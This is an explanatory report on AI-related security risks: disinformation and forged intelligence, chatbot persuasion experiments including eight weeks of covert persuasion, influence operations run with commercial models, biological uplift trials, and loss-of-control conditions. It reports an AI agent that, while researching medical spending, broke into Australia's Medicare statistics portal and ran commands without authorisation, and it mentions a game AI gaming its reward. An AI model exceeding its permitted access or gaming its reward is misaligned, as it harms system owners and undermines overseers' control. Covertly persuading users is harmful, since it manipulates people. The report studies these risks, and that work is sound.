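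A recent mistake came close to the third step. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began planning to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the operation. The case shows that a false report can lead a well-equipped military to plan an operation before anyone catches the error, but it isn't evidence of how often forgers would succeed, because nobody had forged the report.

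AI could also make it harder to check whether information is true. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar quoted in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), warns that AI could overload analysts and leave leaders less time to decide. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a hypothetical cyber operation that inserts fake satellite images into an opponent's intelligence files. That would be much harder than posting a video online, but it would corrupt the evidence that officers use to expose fakes.

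Leaders may also feel pushed to act on stories they doubt. During the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, leaders on social media "felt compelled to manage domestic public opinions and expectations", according to the European Leadership Network. AI-made falsehoods circulated when the two countries fought again in May 2025, but they agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement is sensible but gives little protection against misinformation, because the person deciding may be looking at a forgery. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the related worry that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

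### A false rumour that starts a bank run

A bank run is the clearest case of how a false belief can come true because people act on it. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million and has £15 million in cash and £93 million in loans, which it could sell in a hurry for only 80% of their value. Its assets exceed its deposits by £8 million, and it loses £250,000 of that for every £1 million it raises by selling loans. Once depositors withdraw more than £47 million, the £8 million is gone and the bank can't repay everyone, although it was sound before the run. Even a customer who knows that the rumour is false has a reason to withdraw, because other customers may believe it.

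To start a bank run, a forger has to invent a rumour, get it to many depositors at once, and persuade enough of them to move their money before the authorities respond. AI helps with the first two steps. It can fake a recording of the bank's chief executive and operate hundreds of social media accounts that pose as customers complaining they can't withdraw their money.

The least certain part is whether enough people would move their money. Deposit insurance protects most ordinary customers, and a central bank can lend cash to a sound bank so that it doesn't have to sell its loans. In a 2025 British survey by Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, about 60% of the bank customers who saw AI-made false stories said they were at least somewhat likely to move their money, though saying this is much easier than doing it.

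Rumours have started bank runs without AI. In 1973, Japanese schoolgirls joked about whether a local credit union was safe, and the joke grew into a rumour that led depositors to rush to withdraw their money. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, but that bank had real losses and most of its deposits were uninsured. AI-made rumours are probably most dangerous to banks that are already weak, and a run would be catastrophic only if the panic spread to many other banks.

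### A slow loss of shared facts

In this scenario, fakes and false accusations of fakery make people less sure what to trust, even if no single forgery succeeds. People turn to sources that suit their own side, until they no longer agree on who won an election or whether a flood is coming. In the most extreme version that Schroeder and colleagues describe, AI swarms spread doubt about courts, election commissions and statistics offices until the public accepts "emergency" measures such as a postponed election.

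The weakest step in this argument is from doubting strangers online to doubting sources that people already trust. Simon and Altay think people who can't tell which videos are real may instead rely more on broadcasters that have a reputation to lose. They also cite a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes lowered the credibility of all types of media, so the question is open.

A few people turning against an emergency service can be enough to disrupt it. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, people spread false rumours, mostly without AI, that the US government was withholding aid or seizing land. Federal workers in part of North Carolina paused some of their work after reports of threats.

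### The sceptics' argument, premise by premise

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, and *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. They rely on three premises, about demand, distribution and the low cost of older fakes.

**People mostly choose to read what they already want to believe.** A small and very active group reads most online misinformation. These people seek it out because they distrust institutions or strongly support a party. Anyone who wants false stories about a politician they hate can already find plenty, so a larger supply would change little.

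This argument is convincing for party politics, but less so for questions on which people have no side. A customer who wonders whether the bank will open tomorrow has no political reason to believe one answer over the other. Misleading a small group can also do a great deal of damage if it includes the bank's largest depositors. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

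**Attention and distribution are scarcer than content.** AI makes posts easier to write, but people have no more time to read them, and propagandists still have to get them in front of readers.

Swarms of fake accounts can partly solve the problem of reaching an audience, by liking and sharing one another's posts until a platform's algorithm treats them as popular. Chatbots are a better way to reach people, since hundreds of millions use them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and often gets one answer instead of the several links a search engine would offer. Propagandists could try to influence that answer through the web pages the model learns from, and the company that runs the chatbot could change it directly.

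Simon and Altay reply that only 7% of people in a 2025 survey used AI to get news, that AI companies guard their systems well, and that people would notice all but the subtlest manipulation. They can't rule out manipulation by the companies themselves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly, as Simon and Altay would expect, but the change was so crude that the incident is little evidence of whether they would notice a careful one.

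Sceptics have had to extend their argument as the technology changed. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them as "entirely speculative". Two years later, Simon and Altay devoted a section to AI companions. They argued that even romantic partners rarely change each other's politics, so a chatbot probably won't either. The comparison is imperfect because most couples aren't trying to convert each other, and a propagandist could use chatbots to test different approaches on thousands of people.

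**Cheap fakes worked before AI.** Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. One video made Kamala Harris's speech sound slurred just by slowing it down. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit the legal and reputational risks.

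One video is cheap at $300, but ten thousand local versions at that price would cost $3 million. Photo editing also can't produce a live conversation. These replies support worrying about swarms and chatbots more than about any single deepfake.

Kapoor and Narayanan also exclude financial scams from their argument, accepting that a more sophisticated video could be more convincing there. This exception matters more than they suggest, because a forged military order resembles a scam. It has to fool a few well-informed people who may not want to believe it, so a crude edit of the kind that pleases partisans would probably fail. The sceptics' case is therefore weaker against the fear of a well-timed forgery than against the fear that AI will swing elections.

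### Security threat or excuse for censorship?

Some governments treat information manipulation as a security matter because foreign states use it against them. In 2021 France created Viginum, an agency within its defence and security secretariat that looks for foreign manipulation online. Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, believes that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely, and says that hoaxers have used AI against his command's staff (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). Calling the problem a security threat can bring in money and intelligence agencies, which makes sense when a foreign army is faking its victories.

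Governments can also use the label "misinformation" to justify censorship. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its armed forces, and courts have since jailed people for speaking about the killing of civilians in Ukraine.

The problem is harder for democracies. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. Supporters of the ruling thought it had protected the election from manipulation, while critics, including US vice-president JD Vance, thought it had overruled the voters on weak evidence. The Trump administration has made opposition to government "censorship" official policy, and Tucker reports that American offices tracking foreign influence have since been weakened.

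To avoid making anyone the judge of truth, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for accounts that coordinate suspiciously, whatever those accounts post. This could catch the thousand fake nurses even if all their figures were accurate. But genuine protesters also post the same slogan within minutes of one another, and identity checks that keep out bots can expose dissidents who need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove they are human without giving their names in public, and having the detection systems independently audited. These safeguards would help most in countries with independent courts and regulators, because elsewhere the government that the protesters oppose may also control the auditors.

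## What does the evidence show about AI persuasion and propaganda?

In experiments, AI chatbots change people's political opinions more than champion debaters do. Propagandists working for Russia, China and Iran also use AI. Neither finding shows that AI is already changing elections, because few voters may ever discuss politics with a chatbot, and a propagandist can publish thousands of AI-written articles that nobody reads.

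### How far can a chatbot move someone's opinion?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay.

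Talking with the chatbot moved people's opinions an average of 9.4 points further than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's side, opinions moved 15.2 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so the change wasn't just politeness toward the researchers.

Telling a model about the views and background of the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more, making it 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

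The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propaganda office could therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own computers, where no AI company would notice it.

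The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The most likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model that tries to cite many facts runs out of true ones.

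### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who are good at persuasion. Participants chatted by text with either a person or an AI and weren't told which.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
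| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well prepared and had reason to try hard. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

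The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

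In a separate experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral. People who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more, so the AI was about three times as effective. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 12 pence. Canvassers also usually work face to face, where typing speed doesn't matter, and giving away a bonus is easier than giving away your own money.

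When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Opinions about well-known politicians are probably harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a six-minute chat moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is less than half the average effect on policy issues in Britain, but more than political advertisements usually achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two experiments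 with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to have a conversation with someone who would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built their own chatbot service, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided the participants at random for eight weeks:

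- One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument.

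The 21-point figure may look much larger than the effects Hackenburg and colleagues found because it counts the people who crossed into supporting the policy, while theirs average how far everyone moved. On the survey's five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point, or 12% of the scale's length, which is close to the British results. The open conversation therefore worked about as well as earlier research would predict, but the covert persuasion achieved surprisingly little.

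Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Adjusting for people who never encountered the argument doubles the estimated effect from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's opinions normally differ), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

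Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, but a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the last day, the adjusted effect was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because these people chose when to chat and what to chat about.

Even then, the open conversation was more than twice as persuasive. The remaining difference may arise because the covert chatbot said less about basic income, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open debate. Repetition didn't make up for this, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the others.

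A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained version, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

### Which condition resembles a real campaign?

The covert condition is a good model of one fear, that a company might quietly bias the chatbot it already runs. Its results suggest that a single hidden instruction about one policy would have a small effect. They are weaker evidence about a company that trained its model to favour one party on every subject, although that would be easier for outsiders to detect.

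The open conversation is closer to what a political campaign might do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But real voters can ignore the messages, whereas the experiment's participants were there to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure.

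Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, deal with this by separating whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. Adding the rate at which opinions fade gives a simple formula:

Change in the vote = share of voters who have the conversation × change among them × share of the change that lasts until they vote

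If one voter in twenty had a conversation as effective as the open one, the total vote would move by about 1 point. If the conversations took place months earlier and only 14% of the effect survived, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shift would be 0.15 points. A sensible campaign would therefore wait until the last week, when everyone else is also competing for voters' attention.

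The share of voters reached is the least certain number. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000. These shares may grow, and people who ask a chatbot for advice are at least paying attention to its answer.

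Neither condition tests a swarm of fake accounts or a forged military order, so the modest result for covert chatbots offers little reassurance about either.

### Who already uses AI for propaganda?

There is now little doubt that propagandists use AI. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. One in four incidents involved AI. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left the rest unattributed.

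Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. In one, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In another, a company in Istanbul built a system with about a thousand fake accounts to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

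AI can write propaganda, and it can also save propagandists a lot of office work that never appears online. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help run a radio station's coverage. Claude wrote pro-Russian stories, drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and helped score the staff's articles to decide whom to dismiss.

OpenAI has found similar operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user in a likely Russian operation who generated articles that African news sites published under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who probably doesn't exist. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes probably Chinese accounts that posed as Americans complaining that data centres raise electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers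 a fake think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's site and found that 34 were copied from other people's work, which the operators could do without ChatGPT.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to six.

| Operation | Main use of AI | Breakout Scale |
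|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts about US technology policy | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Managing fake accounts, profiling voters | 2 |
| Russian fake think tank | Social media posts promoting its site | Low 3 |
| "Dr Godsin" in African media | Articles and social media posts | Low 4 |
| Russian-run radio coverage in the Central African Republic | Scripts, contracts, staff assessments | 4 |

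The operations that reached the most people placed their material in outlets that already had an audience, such as a radio station and established news sites. Most of those that had to build an audience using fake accounts failed.

One of the Russian operations provides further good evidence for the sceptics' view that distribution is scarcer than content. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote them all together, writing quality can't explain much of the difference.

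### What the threat reports can't see

AI companies can watch an operation being planned, but they can see little of its audience. Anthropic acknowledges that its visibility ends once an operation goes live, so it relies on public posts and other organisations' data. Social media platforms, by contrast, usually notice an operation only when its posts are already circulating. The two can help each other. For example, OpenAI began investigating the "Dr Godsin" case after a lead from Meta, which runs Facebook.

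Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI caught were increasingly using several companies' models. Blocking these users may only move them to other models. Anthropic has seen banned users switch to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

The clearest example involves Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. The same user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its models, as part of a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI learned this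 only because the user came back for help with the report. A more careful operator would not appear in any company's report, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

Government data also has gaps. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the EEAS report that the use of AI has grown "exponentially". But the EEAS warns that the incidents it records are a selective sample and that it doesn't monitor every region or language. Some of the growth could reflect where its analysts looked.

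The organisations also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI builds data centres and was a target of the Chinese posts, so it gains if opposition to data centres appears to come from abroad. But it also says that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had and that it found no evidence of meaningful spread.

Even accurate view counts wouldn't measure harm. Some views are artificial; the Malaysian platform, for example, could order them, and someone asked it for a million on the prime minister's account. An operation can also do serious damage with a tiny audience. Anthropic describes one that cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Convincing one of those contacts could be enough to get someone arrested, yet the operation would rank very low on the Breakout Scale.

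### Has AI changed the result of an election?

Many commentators predicted that a flood of deepfakes would mislead voters in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made falsehoods or deepfakes in that year's British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no clear evidence that they had changed a result. It also found no clear evidence of this in the US presidential election, which its researchers attributed mainly to a lack of data on voters' behaviour.

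These reviews are good evidence that the predicted surge in AI propaganda didn't happen in 2024. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the propaganda that did appear, because counting deepfakes doesn't measure their influence on voters. They also predate the models that beat the champion debaters.

Russian propagandists kept targeting elections in 2025, including those in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, according to the EEAS. Anthropic reported that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help produce stories and amplified false claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and Sandu's party still won a majority.

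The party's win doesn't show that the campaign had no effect. The party might have won by more without it, or the foreign interference might have angered voters and helped the party. Researchers would normally estimate the effect by comparing people who saw the propaganda with people who didn't, but people who follow pro-Russian channels probably disliked Sandu already.

### Why finding no effect can prove little

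Random assignment solves that problem, but an experiment can still be too small to find a real effect. The covert persuasion study was large, expensive and carefully designed, yet its estimate of 1 percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On that measure alone, the result is compatible with no effect or with one big enough to decide many elections.

Suppose someone thinks covert persuasion is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of a given size. The table shows how far they should change their mind if an experiment this precise finds no statistically significant effect.

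| Size of the possible effect | Chance that the experiment would miss it | Probability that it is real, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 82% | 46% |
| 3 points | 29% | 23% |
| 5 points | 2% | 2% |

The null result is strong evidence against a 5-point effect, but it barely changes the probability of a 1-point effect, which falls from 50% to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, researchers would need roughly 29,000 participants instead of about 2,600. For an effect of a tenth of a point, they would need nearly 3 million. (The table and these sample sizes assume a one-sided test, which the study also used and which looks only for movement in the intended direction.)

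Velez and colleagues did find a small effect on their more detailed measure, which combined three questions with five possible answers each. Reducing opinions to yes or no discarded the information that made the effect visible. A vote also records only one choice, so election results are a particularly poor way to detect small changes in opinion.

Small shifts in votes can still decide an election. If one voter in a hundred had switched from Donald Trump to Kamala Harris in 2024, Harris would have won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't have detected that switch, because its margin of error is about 3 points. The study that found no effect from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign surveyed about 1,500 people, so it is reasonable evidence against a large effect but could easily have missed one this small.

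This argument gives no reason to believe that AI propaganda has swung an election, and someone could use it to defend almost any claim about an effect too small to detect. A large effect would also be hard to hide. If AI could sway a tenth of the electorate in a weekend, some results would have differed from the polls by far more than the usual polling error.

The US midterm elections took place on November 3, 2026, and studies that connect what voters saw with how they voted usually take many months. During the covert persuasion study, which ended five weeks before the vote, only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform were about the midterms. If later studies find no effect on the results, they will rule out only effects large enough for them to have detected.

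## Why are biological weapons and loss of control on the same list?

AI-made propaganda is common, but its harm is hard to measure. A biological attack could do enormous harm, though nobody has publicly documented one in which AI made a difference. Loss of control differs from both because it could happen without anyone intending it. Governments named biological weapons and loss of control as dangers at Seoul in 2024 and again in Paris in November 2026, when they also named cyberattacks.

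### What they share with cyberattacks

Officials group cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control partly because all three dangers could come from the same model. A model that can work through a long technical problem may be able to find a software flaw, advise someone in a laboratory, or pursue a task for hours without supervision. A developer can test for these abilities before releasing the model, and a government can ask to see the results.

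The other reason is how bad the worst case could be. Andrew Charlton, an Australian government minister, distinguishes familiar harms from frontier risks that "change the categories we use to think about technology altogether". His examples are AI systems that act with little oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that influence millions of people at once and, "above all", systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Most recent joint texts leave out mass influence, so officials who start from the worst case don't all produce the same list.

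The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the dangers by cause instead. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, cyberattacks and biological weapons fall under malicious use, and loss of control falls under malfunctions, along with invented facts and faulty code.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone have to intend harm? | Usually | Yes | No |
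| Real cases to learn from | Thousands a year | Very few, none known to have depended on AI | A few incidents in 2026, with little known harm |
| What stops the damage | Patches and backups, in hours to weeks | Treatment, isolation and vaccines, over months or years | Shutting the system down, if people still can |

NotPetya isn't known to have killed many people, whereas the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to arrive. The pandemic shows how much harm a pathogen can do, but not how likely anyone is to cause a pandemic deliberately.

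Few deliberate biological attacks are on record. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Because attacks are so rare, officials can infer almost nothing from a year without one about whether AI has made them more likely. They therefore depend on tests even more than with cyberattacks.

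### Testing what AI adds in biology

The cheapest tests are sets of difficult questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score measures what the model knows, not what someone can do with its help.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices by giving them eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit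 of the models.

Other trials ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. Two trials from 2024 found no significant benefit from AI, but in a later one Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53, according to the same comparison. In 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates. Plans by those who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, although the graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable.

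A trial from November 2026 had a more reassuring result, but it is weak evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using the new Beam model and half using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but everyone in the trial had an AI model, so it could only compare the two models with each other. The median score of zero is not very reassuring either, because if a thousand people tried, the danger would depend on how well the best few did.

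### A trial in a real laboratory

Someone can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

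The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Without being taught the techniques, both groups had to work out how to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

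Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Almost nobody had expected this. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

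The result doesn't prove AI was useless. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%.

The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit:

- 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner.
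- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The models often made mistakes on one of the harder tasks, and beginners probably couldn't tell which answers were wrong. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

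### Why a good score need not mean a working weapon

Hong and colleagues gave participants the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let them do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain all of this without attracting attention, join the stages together, recover from failures, and produce and release something that worked. As with a cyberattack, one hard stage can keep the overall chance of success low.

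The 4.16 from the question sets and the 1.4 from the laboratory therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the usual label for such trials, partly because the label doesn't specify what the researchers measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

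The review also warns against treating novices as typical attackers. Someone working alone gains mostly information, while an organised group can combine that information with skills and equipment. Insiders may already have laboratory access, as the FBI believed the anthrax sender did. If AI quadrupled a novice's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million, it would add far less danger than if it raised a skilled group's chance from 10% to 14%, even though the latter is only a 1.4-fold increase.

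These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main gap in the evidence. The largest laboratory trial tested beginners using models from 2025. Trained biologists using models from late 2026 may gain much more, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, or they may gain little, because they already know most of what the models could tell them.

### What would have to go wrong for people to lose control?

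In September 2026, at a meeting at UN headquarters, Yoshua Bengio said that serious AI risks arise when three conditions hold together. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports them as follows:

- the system has a goal that people didn't intend;
- it has enough ability to pursue that goal;
- its environment allows it to act.

Developers can easily give an AI system a goal they didn't intend. They train many systems by rewarding them, and a system learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. In an example Charlton gives, OpenAI researchers in 2016 rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle round hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This was harmless because the AI could only steer a boat in a game.

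Ability isn't enough either, since the models that defeated Britain's hardest cyber range were doing what the testers had asked, on a simulated network. The environment matters because an AI system can do far more with internet access, passwords, money or people willing to help it. Bengio pointed out that a system may not need to defeat technical defences if it can persuade a person to let it through.

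Since the conditions must all hold at once, removing any one of them prevents the danger. The environment is the easiest to change, because a company can quickly disconnect an agent from the internet. But an agent without internet access is much less useful, so companies will keep wanting to give agents more access.

Bengio's conditions explain how an incident could begin. For it to become a catastrophe, the system would also have to do great harm before people could stop it. Bengio thinks it "almost certain" that some AI will get through our defences if abilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's intentions. He believes the problem can be solved, however. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 safety report, experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

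### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency.

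The agent then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

The delay in reporting the incident was more alarming than the damage it caused. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of training and test runs, but the company did not tell the Australian agency until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff noticed the email the next day.

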